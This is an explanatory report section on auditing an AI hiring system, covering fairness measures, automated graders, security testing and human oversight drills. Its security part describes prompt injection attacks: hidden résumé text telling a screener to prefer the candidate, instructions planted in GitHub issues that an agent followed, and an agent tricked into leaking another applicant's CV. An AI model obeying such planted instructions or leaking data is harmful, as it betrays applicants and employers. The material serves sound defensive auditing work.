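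The guidelines may not last. In June 2026, the US Justice Department declared them unconstitutional in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office argued that holding employers liable for unequal results, regardless of their likely intent, pushes them to make decisions based on race. Lawyers and economists quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) said the opinion isn't binding and doesn't protect employers from private lawsuits or state enforcement. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind parts of the guidelines starting in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

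The employer can keep 0.80 as its own stop condition whatever happens to the guidelines. The opinion matters more for how the employer repairs the system. The Office of Legal Counsel treats even a neutral-looking change as intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance, so raising one group's scores until the ratio reaches 0.80 would be legally dangerous.

### Why fairness measures conflict

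A model can fail the four-fifths rule even if it makes no mistakes. If 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants were qualified, a model that selected exactly the qualified people would have an impact ratio of 0.67. A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually have the outcome in question. Alsayed (2026) notes in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* that many definitions of fairness are mathematically incompatible when base rates differ.

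The dispute over COMPAS arose from such a conflict. ProPublica found that false positives were more common among Black defendants, while the developer, Northpointe, relied on calibration. Vadlamani and colleagues describe how AVOIR, a tool for auditing fairness, can validate both claims. Invented figures for two groups of 1,000 defendants show how both can be true.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
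| Defendants who reoffend (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 400 (40%) |
| Marked high-risk | 750 | 500 |
| Share of those marked high-risk who reoffend | 450 of 750 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Share of those marked low-risk who reoffend | 50 of 250 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly marked high-risk | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 600 (33%) |
| Share of reoffenders wrongly marked low-risk | 50 of 500 (10%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |

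People with the same mark reoffend at the same rate in both groups, which meets Northpointe's standard of fairness. But people who will not reoffend are almost twice as likely to get a high-risk mark in group A as in group B, which is ProPublica's complaint.

Adjusting the tool can't remove the conflict. Let *b* be the base rate, *v* the share of high-risk marks that prove right and *m* the share of reoffenders the tool misses. The false positive rate is then

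FPR = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

For group A, this gives an FPR of 1 × 0.67 × 0.9 = 60%. If two groups have the same *v* but different base rates, they can't also have the same FPR and the same *m*, unless the tool never raises a false alarm or never catches a reoffender.

Northpointe's measure is easiest to defend from the judge's position. If a high-risk label meant a 60% risk of reoffending for one group and 45% for another, a judge who treated the labels alike would treat unequal risks as equal. ProPublica's measure fits the position of a defendant who won't reoffend but has a greater chance of being wrongly labelled high-risk because of other people's behaviour. The base rates are also questionable, because courts know about arrests and convictions rather than all offences. Heavier policing of one group can raise its recorded rate of reoffending, so even a tool perfectly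 calibrated to those records can overstate that group's risk.

The parties have to decide beforehand which error matters most, because an auditor can't resolve this with better statistics. For the hiring model, that error is rejecting qualified people. Suppose that 1,000 of a month's 1,500 qualified applicants are men and 500 are women, and that the model wrongly rejects 20 of the men and 40 of the women. Its overall false rejection rate is still 4.0%, but the rate is 2% for men and 8% for women. The impact ratio might not show this difference if the model also selected enough unqualified women. The employer's four conditions don't limit the difference, so the auditor should ask for a limit and record when and why the parties added it.

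### Small, overlapping and unknown groups

The US guidelines don't call for impact calculations for groups that make up less than 2% of the relevant populations, and New York City lets auditors leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data. For a small employer, these thresholds avoid conclusions based on a handful of people. For the employer in the example, 2% is 200 applicants a month, or 600 a quarter, which is more people than in the whole survey. The auditor should set the minimum as a number of people rather than a percentage, and combine several months of data if necessary, as long as the model didn't change during that time.

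Testing for bias by sex and by race separately can also miss disparities between groups defined by both. Suppose the model selects 30 of 100 white men, 20 of 100 white women, 20 of 100 Black men and 30 of 100 Black women. Men and women have the same selection rate, 25%, and so do Black and white applicants. Both impact ratios are 1.0, but white women and Black men get interviews at two-thirds the rate of white men and Black women.

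The EEOC says in its answers that such a pattern is unlikely and doesn't require employers to look for it, whereas New York City requires figures for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. New York's approach is better suited to a model that can learn from combinations of many details, but it produces more false alarms. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons where no real differences exist, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant. A suspicious result for a subgroup is therefore a reason to test that subgroup again on new applications.

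#### When nobody knows who belongs to which group

Many organisations don't record the group data these calculations need. Hall (2022), in *What We Learned Auditing Sophisticated AI for Bias*, reports that some cite privacy as the reason, and considers that position generally indefensible. Large American lenders have tested their models for years by inferring race from surnames and ZIP codes. This can reveal a pattern across thousands of people, but it is unreliable for individuals, and random errors make groups look more alike than they are. If the true selection rates are 30% and 20%, and 15% of the people in each of two equal groups are assigned to the other group, the measured rates will be 28.5% and 21.5%, which raises the impact ratio from 0.67 to 0.75.

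Applicants could instead state their group on a separate form withheld from both the model and the recruiters. Some will decline, and the audit report should include the number who do. New York's rule requires this count, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Under the US guidelines, agencies may infer adverse impact from missing records if the employer has too few members of a group in the job.

Some people don't appear in the data. Hall gives the example of applicants with disabilities who can't use a hiring system because they can't see the screen or struggle to type. Among those who complete the form, selection rates could still be equal across groups. To find this problem, the auditor has to test the form with people who use screen readers and other aids.

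### Scoring free text and the work of agents

The hiring system also produces outputs more complicated than a score or a yes or no, such as the condensed CVs and the booking agent's replies to applicants. Hall recommends first turning such outputs into a yes-or-no result or a single number, so that ordinary statistics apply. For a condensed CV, the auditor could check whether it omits a qualification and whether it mentions a job the applicant never had.

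Auditors need to check both an agent's result and the steps it took to get there. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) has experts judge whether a web agent succeeded, whether it caused unintended side effects and whether it repeated unnecessary actions. For the booking agent, the auditor can check that the calendar shows the right applicant at the right time, then read the log to see whether the agent cancelled somebody else's interview to make room. Fixed rules can handle the calendar check but can be too rigid for longer tasks. *AgentRewardBench* found that rule-based scoring rejected many runs that experts accepted.

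Human graders are slow and don't always agree. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students judged 931 runs by phone agents, and pairs of them agreed on whether a run succeeded 88.4% of the time. Auditors can therefore increasingly use an automated grader, a language model that scores another system's output against written criteria.

#### How reliable automated graders are

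The reliability of automated graders varies widely. Researchers often measure agreement by kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) cites a review of 49 studies of automated grading in which kappa ranged from 0.45 to 0.99.

A grader can be too generous or too strict. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested an assistant that answers students' questions about university policy. Its grader, GPT-5.4, gave an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, while people gave 1.24. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.14 for correctness and 0.40 for whether answers stuck to the supplied documents. The grader in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, was too strict. It agreed with people on 88.3% of answers, but in nearly all the other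 cases it rejected answers that people accepted.

The grading procedure also affects the results. *iOSWorld* (2026) compared two automated graders with human graders on 128 runs by a phone agent. The grader that assessed each run as a whole incorrectly passed 79 criteria and incorrectly failed 69, so its errors roughly cancelled out. The grader that examined each step separately incorrectly passed 188, because it accepted a criterion if any screenshot showed evidence for it. Such a grader might pass a booking agent that made an appointment and then deleted it.

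An AI grader that performs well on human writing may not do so on text written by AI. *BenGER* (2026) tested whether AI graders could replace a human reviewer of answers to German legal problems. GPT-5.4-mini passed the test on answers by people and failed it on answers by language models, although the study had too few reviewers to confirm the difference. Graders also tend to favour text they generated themselves, according to research summarised in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). Both problems matter for hiring, because a grader could reward applicants for using a particular AI assistant. Checking that the grader gives the same marks twice won't reveal this, since it can be consistently wrong.

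#### Correcting a grader's mistakes

The auditor can measure a grader's errors on a sample that people have also marked, and then correct its results on a larger set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) bases the correction on two rates. Let *q*₁ be the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, *q*₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects, and *g* the share of all answers that it accepts. The corrected estimate is

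(*g* + *q*₀ − 1) ÷ (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

In *Beyond Case Law*, the grader accepted 62.1% of the answers, while people accepted 72.0%. The grader agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers but still understated the system's performance by about ten percentage points. It accepted 85% of the answers that people accepted (*q*₁) and rejected about 97% of those that people rejected (*q*₀), and the formula recovers the 72% from these rates. On new answers, the correction works only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates as before, and the confidence interval has to allow for uncertainty in both the large set and the sample that people marked.

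Human markers can also be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that treating their marks as the truth measures agreement with the markers and carries their errors into the correction. This problem is greatest in tasks that are judged on overall impression. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that, where human markers disagree, an AI grader can reproduce the general spread of their marks without telling strong work from weak.

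For the hiring system, an automated grader could safely do some of the checking of condensed CVs, where a recruiter can confirm a missing qualification by looking at the original. Deciding who is qualified is much closer to an overall impression. The auditor could use a grader to find likely wrongful rejections among the 8,000 each month, but recruiters should still decide which are errors and reread a random sample of the applications the grader didn't flag.

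## Testing security

In a security test, the auditor looks for what an applicant, a recruiter, a supplier's employee or a stranger could deliberately make the hiring system do. Performance tests show only how the model treats people who apply in good faith. The 10 days planned for security have to cover standard IT security checks as well as attacks that work only because the system contains a model.

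### What an ordinary IT audit covers

Much of the security testing would be the same for a payroll system. The auditor checks who has an account, whether former staff still have one, how quickly the companies install security patches, and where they keep secrets such as passwords and the keys that programs use to log in to one another. The auditor also checks whether the companies' suppliers take the same precautions. The inventory of components and permissions shows where to make these checks.

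These checks should come early, because ordinary weaknesses often determine how much damage an AI-specific attack can do. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two authorized tests from 2025 in which an IBM team tried to break into commercial agent products. One product read bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub and proposed fixes. Anyone who could file a report could hide instructions in it, and the agent followed them. That weakness was specific to AI, but the testers took over the computer behind the agent through familiar ones. The list of permitted commands allowed too much, and poor isolation left copies of other projects' code within reach. The paper gives no success rates, so it shows that such attacks were possible in professionally reviewed products, but not how often they would work.

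### Attacks specific to AI

The auditor begins with the threat model, a document that sets out who might attack the system, where they could get in and what they could reach from there. Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, points out that a résumé screener reads a document written by the person it is evaluating. If the software company's threat model covers hackers and dishonest staff but leaves out applicants, that omission is a finding even before the auditor runs any tests.

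| Attack | In the hiring example | Evidence the auditor asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data: someone plants misleading examples in what the model learns from | A dishonest supplier alters some of the 400,000 training applications | The source and date of each batch, and a log of who changed it |
| Manipulated inputs: someone shapes an input so that the model misjudges it | An applicant adds a list of skills in white text on a white page | Scores for the same CVs with and without the hidden text |
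| Hidden instructions: content that the system reads contains commands | An email tells the booking agent to send out other people's applications | A test report with attempts and success rates, and logs of the agent's actions |
| Leakage: outputs reveal the training data | Someone works out that a named person's application was in the data | Results of attempts to extract known records, and query logs |
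| Theft: someone copies the model or builds an imitation from its answers | A competitor downloads the model file or sends it thousands of CVs | Access logs for the file, limits on queries and tests of those limits |

Security researchers call hidden instructions "indirect prompt injection". A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text, so it can mistake one for the other. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition with about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Attacks placed in third-party content succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct requests. An auditor who tests only what users type into the booking agent would therefore miss the kind of attack that succeeded more often.

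The European standards body ETSI warns in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It recommends recording at least the source of public training data and when it was collected, so that a developer who hears of a poisoned website can check whether the model was trained on it.

Leakage can do harm even if nobody recovers a whole CV. The training data came from people applying to 12 other employers, so confirming that a person is in it could reveal to their current boss that they had been looking for another job. ETSI requires developers to keep non-public training data inside their training and development environments. It also requires controls against attacks through a model's public interface, such as a limit on the rate of queries. The auditor can test such a limit by trying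 to exceed it.

For each failed test, the auditor also asks for the fix and a retest of the repaired version, because a closed ticket shows only that somebody considered the problem solved. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) have auditors confirm that the company verified its fixes after deploying them.

### Using standards to check coverage

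Published catalogues help auditors find attacks they would forget if they worked from memory. MITRE ATLAS lists techniques that attackers use against AI systems, along with possible defences. OWASP, a software security project, ranks the main risks of applications built on language models and puts prompt injection first. ETSI sets out 13 principles that cover a system from design to disposal. The Cloud Security Alliance's control matrix is the most useful for planning fieldwork, because its guidelines pair each control with evidence to request. For agents, the Alliance tells auditors to request a list of permitted actions, check that a technical control enforces it, and search the logs for violations.

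The auditor can list the ATLAS techniques that apply to the hiring system in a table, with the matching test or control beside each one. An empty cell means that either the companies' defences or the audit has a gap. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, caution that ATLAS is a vocabulary and doesn't include a method for judging evidence. They scored controls from 0 to 3 using files such as component lists and scan reports, then calculated how feasible each technique remained. For five open-source projects, they repeated the calculation as if one set of controls had the maximum score. Many techniques became less feasible, but the worst remaining risk didn't change, because it depended on controls outside that set. The average score can therefore improve without making the easiest attack any harder.

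A standard can also require less than the auditor needs. ETSI requires a security test before release, but it only recommends using independent testers and treating a major update as a new version that needs fresh tests. For a model that the software company updates every quarter, the auditor should insist on both.

### Hidden text in real résumés

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ for text that software could read and people couldn't see, and found it in 2,030, about 1%. In the dataset with the longer history, the share was 0.6% to 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025. More than 90% of the résumés with hidden text hid only skills, experience or other keywords, and no instructions.

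At that rate, the employer would receive about 100 such applications a month, and between four and ten of them would contain instructions. Off-the-shelf detectors would be little help. Zhang and colleagues tried three on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had hidden text. One found seven of the 100 and another found five. The third found 87, but it also flagged nearly everything else. Because a hidden list of skills reads like any other, comparing the visible page with the text that software extracts from it worked much better.

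The study measured how often applicants try this, not whether it gets them an interview. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two language models rank pools of ten synthetic résumés, then added one sentence to a résumé telling the model to prefer it. Among equally experienced candidates, the résumé moved up in 85% of rounds with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 60% with GPT-4o-mini. In a mixed pool, DeepSeek moved a less experienced candidate up by an average of 6.5 places. The advantage shrank towards nothing as more candidates added the sentence. The pools were small and covered one job, and neither model is current, so the percentages don't carry over to the hiring system, but the same design can be used to test it.

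The auditor could take 100 real applications that scored just below the cut-off, where a small rise changes the outcome, and run each one with and without hidden text. The auditor would then check the log to see whether the text was still there after the step that condenses the CV, and whether the score changed. As with other test copies, the employer must keep these copies out of the selection. Barach also measures attacks by their effect on the screening result, which is better than counting how many hidden passages a filter catches.

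Barach's results on defences need more caution. Filters that removed suspicious wording still left 16.7% of attacks effective, whereas marking the résumé as data that the model must not obey stopped all of them. But the test used a simulated screener that looked for commands only outside the marked area, so the perfect result follows from its design. A real language model may obey a command inside the markers, so the auditor has to test the actual model.

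### Why a low success rate can mislead

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models about 272,000 times. The models worked as agents on routine tasks, such as checking a user's email, and the attacker controlled one piece of what they read. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without any sign of it in the reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have replaced most of these, and the organisers have repeated the competition several times, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

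Participants succeeded in 0.5% of their attacks on Opus 4.5, but got at least one through in 13 of 37 scenarios. The rate includes beginners' mistakes and half-formed ideas, and an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance, 200 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). The attacker could then reuse the attack that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

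Attackers in the competition had the advantage of seeing the whole conversation before writing their text, but they couldn't follow up after the agent replied. The competition's attack success rates are therefore a poor forecast of how often a deployed agent will fail, though they show that determined people found a way past every model.

Fixed tests, in which the auditor runs a stored collection of known attacks, are weaker evidence still. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) demonstrated this with an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. A team then developed attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the team had held back.

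If every stored attack fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the likely success rate, but only for attacks drawn from the same collection. An attacker can use one from outside it, and the developer may have trained the model to resist published attacks.

Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. When CAISI tried five malicious tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% on a single try to 80%. If every task had had a 57% chance on each try, 25 tries would have made success almost certain, so the remaining failures must come from tasks the agent resisted more consistently. This variation and the tasks' differing severity, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, are reasons to report each task separately.

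A useful test report therefore gives the version and defences tested, the number of attempts at each harmful outcome, the testers' skill and hours, and whether they could change tactics after a failure. For the hiring system, the auditor might spend one of the 10 days on stored attacks, which are quick to run and catch old mistakes, and three on a specialist who is free to adapt. If the specialist finds nothing, the auditor should report three days' work without a successful attack, and shouldn't convert that into a probability that the system is safe.

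### Findings that call for immediate restriction

None of the four conditions for the hiring model covers security. The employer and the auditor should add one that does, and record when and why they added it. It could require the employer to close any route through the system on the same day a tester shows that an outsider can use it to reach sensitive data or trigger a consequential action. The condition sets no minimum success rate, because one success may be enough to expose every application on file.

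Suppose the specialist writes to the booking agent as an ordinary applicant, and in 1 of 40 attempts the agent replies with another applicant's CV. The auditor has planted invented applicants, so no real person's data leaves the company. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 13%, but the employer doesn't need to know it before acting, because the agent runs under a recruiter's account and the same method may give access to all the applications and to the function that reverses rejections.

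The employer should remove the agent's access to the recruiter's account and leave it only the calendar, or switch the agent off and have people book the interviews. The scoring model can keep running if the fault doesn't affect it. Instructing the agent never to share CVs would be much weaker, because the attack works by getting the agent to ignore its instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the general case for treating the model as untrusted and enforcing limits outside it. Many agents lack such limits. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), researchers attacked four agents, and none could prevent the theft of another user's data or the sending of unauthorised messages.

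How well human approval protects a system depends on what the person sees. The developers of the GitHub agent that the IBM team tested assumed that anyone who asked it to look at a report had consented to whatever it did next. Eykholt and colleagues hid their instructions so that a reviewer reading the page wouldn't see them. A recruiter who approves the agent's emails needs to see the recipient and the attachment, because the applicant's message may look harmless.

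Some ordinary IT findings are just as urgent, such as a public website that exposes an administrator password that still works. If someone appears to have used the password already, incident response takes over. A missing threat model, or an overdue patch on a computer that outsiders can't reach, can usually be given a deadline of a few weeks. Skills listed in invisible text that win an applicant an undeserved interview fall in between. The interviewer will probably notice that the applicant lacks them, but because the employer selects by rank, another applicant has already lost an interview. Until the software company removes invisible text before scoring, recruiters could compare the visible page with the extracted text for everyone the model selects.

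## Testing whether people can control the system

Several of the safeguards described so far depend on work by recruiters, such as reading every application the model would reject and comparing résumés with the text that software extracts from them. The auditor therefore has to find out whether recruiters can do this work and whether anyone can stop the model when something goes wrong.

People control a system when they can understand, override and stop it in practice. To do this, they need information about what the system did, the competence to judge it, enough time, the authority to disagree and a working means to override or stop the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adds that reviewers must want to prevent harm. It gives examples of oversight that lacked some of these conditions. In Poland, employment advisers could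 formally overrule an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups, but they had too many cases and too little training, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated welfare debts, but their targets rewarded the number of notices they issued.

### Three forms of human control

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes a person who takes part in every decision as "in the loop" and one who supervises and steps in when necessary as "on the loop". People can also review decisions afterwards.

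| Form | In the hiring example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each output | A recruiter reads each application before the employer sends a rejection | Recruiters may approve without reading |
| Supervising with power to intervene | A recruiter watches the day's results and can pause the model | Some rejections go out before anyone notices a problem |
| Reviewing afterwards | A recruiter rereads 200 of last month's 8,000 rejections | The harm may already have happened, and nobody rereads the other 7,800 |

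An employer may wrongly believe that its staff approve each output. *Meaningful human involvement*, a report by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes a manager trained to review every candidate's score. The manager concentrates on candidates marked green and only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The regulator treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated decisions, even though the manager clicked to reject them. It found that most employers it dealt with thought their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools were making them.

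Reviews after the event are more useful if the employer records how long each mistake went unnoticed. If a recruiter discovers a wrongful rejection after three days, the employer can still invite the applicant, but after three months somebody else probably has the job. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording this delay for research work produced by AI, along with who reviewed the work and how serious the defects were.

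### The Dagstuhl template

In 2025, researchers from fields including computer science, psychology and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany and developed a template for documenting who controls an AI system and how. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents the template with four worked cases, including one about hiring.

The template begins with the "task layer", which covers the task, the AI system, the people who use it and their organisation. In the invented example, these are the selection of 2,000 applicants from 10,000, version 4 of the model, the recruiters and the employer. The "oversight layer" describes the people who oversee these at three levels: individual outputs in real time, systemic patterns that appear over weeks or months, and compliance with laws and contracts. At each level, the overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to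 do and intervene. The employer fills in the oversight layer as follows.

| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Catch wrongful rejections | Notice more errors or wider gaps between groups | Check that hiring is lawful |
| Technology | A screen with the CV and score | A monthly report | A complaints log |
| Personnel | Recruiters | The employer's analyst and the software company's engineer | An employment lawyer |
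| Organisation | Three minutes per application | A monthly call between the companies | Quarterly report to the board |
| Monitor | Every rejection | Error and selection rates | Complaints and audit findings |
| Assess risk | Is this person qualified? | Are the rates near their limits? | Could this break the law? |
| Decide | *Blank* | Apply the agreed conditions | Follow legal advice |
| Intervene | Reverse the rejection or request a halt | Request a repair or a halt | Order a halt |

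The blank cell means that nobody has told the recruiters when to reverse a rejection. The problem in the systemic column is that the analyst and the engineer may each assume the other is checking the report. Gaube and colleagues found a similar risk in their own hiring case, which had two designated overseers. In that case, the overseers rely largely on training and discretion to decide when to intervene, which gives an auditor little to test. A firmer rule would require recruiters to reverse a rejection whenever they would have invited the applicant without seeing the score.

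A completed template shows only what the employer intends. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with experiments that measure whether overseers catch errors. Checklists take less time and expertise, but a system may pass one even if its controls don't work. Experiments take more of both, and their results may not apply in other settings. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear answer. For a system that rejects 8,000 people a month, the auditor should run one even if the answers look clear, because the employer could truthfully tick "has a stop button" even if nobody knows how to use it.

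### Experiments on people who check AI

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a hiring experiment in which 528 people completed 1,526 screening tasks. For each task, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When simulated AI recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. The researchers had matched the candidates for quality, so participants lost little by following the advice. The effect could be smaller when one applicant is clearly better.

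Professionals followed AI much less closely in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The study recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that measured whether they repaid money. One group of professionals had no AI advice. A second had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

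The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very often. They chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, even when the gap in grades was large. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The advice still affected their choices, though. They favoured women without AI, neither sex with the fair model, and men with the discriminatory one. So reviewers can reject much of a model's advice and still pass on its bias. In the Commission's summary of the study, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

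Other experiments suggest that the amount of automation bias depends on who is reviewing and what they have at stake:

- *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimated that, on easy items in an identification task, cadets at the US military academy followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time, and members of the public 18.2%.
- In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in about 7% of cases, although AI advice improved performance overall. Time pressure didn't noticeably change how often it occurred but seemed to make the resulting errors worse.
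- *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts doing realistic tasks, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort.

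Evidence from real recruitment also suggests that people can improve on a model. Kaya and Bogers studied 58,765 searches for candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters could look at a list of AI-recommended candidates before searching the database themselves, or skip it. Recruiters working alone produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then searched produced the fairest lists. The recruiters decided when to use the recommendations, so differences between the jobs could explain part of the result. The study also didn't measure whether the best people got the jobs. Still, it suggests that review works better when people have to look for candidates themselves. Recruiters who only approve a queue of rejections have less reason to think about each one.

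With results this varied, an auditor can't borrow a figure from another workplace and has to test the employer's own recruiters.

### Override rates and seeded errors

The override rate is the share of a system's outputs that reviewers reverse. According to the EDPS, an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. This could mean that officers trusted the system too much or that it was usually right.

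Suppose the employer tries out human review for a month. Recruiters read the 8,000 applications the model would reject and reverse nine of the rejections, all correctly. The override rate is about 0.11%. In general, the rate is

*r* = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

where *e* is the share of the model's rejections that are wrong, *d* is the share of wrong rejections that reviewers reverse, and *f* is the share of correct rejections that they reverse. Here *f* is zero. Nine reversals could mean that the model made nine mistakes and the recruiters caught them all. They could also mean that it made 60 mistakes and the recruiters caught 15%. The performance test points to about 60 mistakes a month, but its margin of error is wide, and it says nothing directly about the recruiters.

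The auditor can measure *d* directly by seeding errors. The auditor takes the 40 applications that the model wrongly rejected in the performance test, changes the names and dates, and mixes the copies in with the month's rejections. The recruiters know that tests happen but not when. They reverse only 6 of the 40, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 29%. The low override rate therefore reflects poor checking. If they had reversed 38, the same override rate would have suggested that the model wrongly rejects few applications.

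The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends planting anomalies regularly and recording how accurately and quickly people respond, provided the tests harm nobody. Airports use a similar method to keep security staff alert, with software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images. The planted errors should also be rare and realistic. Recruiters would notice if the system rejected a surgeon for a surgeon's job, but that wouldn't show whether they catch the mistakes the model actually makes.

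#### Why the recruiters missed so many

Recruiters who screened the same applications by hand, without seeing scores, had accepted 15 of these 40 people. This suggests that seeing a low score first made the reviewers' decisions worse, but also that these cases were hard to judge at normal working speed.

The auditor then watches the recruiters work and checks the times in the log. The recruiters spend an average of 40 seconds on each application instead of the planned three minutes, or about 90 hours in the month instead of 400. Agreeing with the model takes one click, while reversing it requires a written reason. ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's audit toolkit, calls for organisations to log the reasons for overrides. This is sensible, but reviewers have an incentive to agree if only disagreement takes extra work. The employer could require a short reason for both.

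Interviews can reveal problems that don't appear in logs. Several recruiters tell the auditor that they thought they needed a manager's permission to reverse a rejection. The auditor should interview them without their managers present and ask about particular cases, such as the last time they disagreed with the model. Asking whether they feel able to spot mistakes would be less useful. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking an AI agent's work found errors faster and felt more confident when they used a new display, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

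The employer now hides the score until the recruiter has recorded a decision, tells recruiters that they can reverse rejections themselves, and limits each recruiter to 140 applications a day, which allows three minutes per application. None of the original stop conditions covers the quality of review, so before a second trial the parties add a requirement that recruiters catch more than half of the seeded errors, with the whole confidence interval above 50%.

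A different group of recruiters then catches 30 of the same 40 errors, or 75%, with an interval from about 60% to 86%. They meet the new condition. At that rate, they would miss about 15 wrongful rejections a month, compared with 51 at the first trial's rate. They also reverse 2% of the correct rejections, which would mean about 160 unnecessary interviews a month. The employer has to keep planting errors after the audit, because people tend to become less watchful when they rarely see a mistake.

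### The halt drill

The EU AI Act requires a stop function, but this will help only if somebody can reach it and has permission to use it. The EDPS checklist says that operators should be able to stop a whole system without fear of punishment, and that organisations should measure reaction times. The checklist sets no time limit, while the employer's limit is 15 minutes.

Without warning, the auditor tells the recruiter on duty to respond as if the model were rejecting every applicant from one town.

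| Minutes elapsed | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The recruiter receives the report and looks for the head of recruitment |
| 9 | The recruiter learns that the head is on a plane and calls the deputy |
| 16 | The deputy agrees to a halt but finds that the password for the control screen has expired |
| 22 | The deputy gets through to the software company's support line |
| 40 | An engineer at the software company stops the model |

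The auditor stops timing only when a new test application no longer receives a score. The drill takes 40 minutes, so the employer does not meet the condition. In a real emergency, the model would have scored about nine more people in that time.

The model therefore stays restricted, with a recruiter approving every rejection, until a repeat drill succeeds. To check this restriction, the auditor tries to send an unapproved rejection to a test address, and the email system blocks it.

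The employer lost 16 minutes getting permission and another 24 getting access. It could let any recruiter on duty pause the model and give each recruiter a working account. The repeat drill should be held at night or on a weekend, because people apply at all hours and the first drill was held on a weekday morning.

### Agents that act faster than people can review

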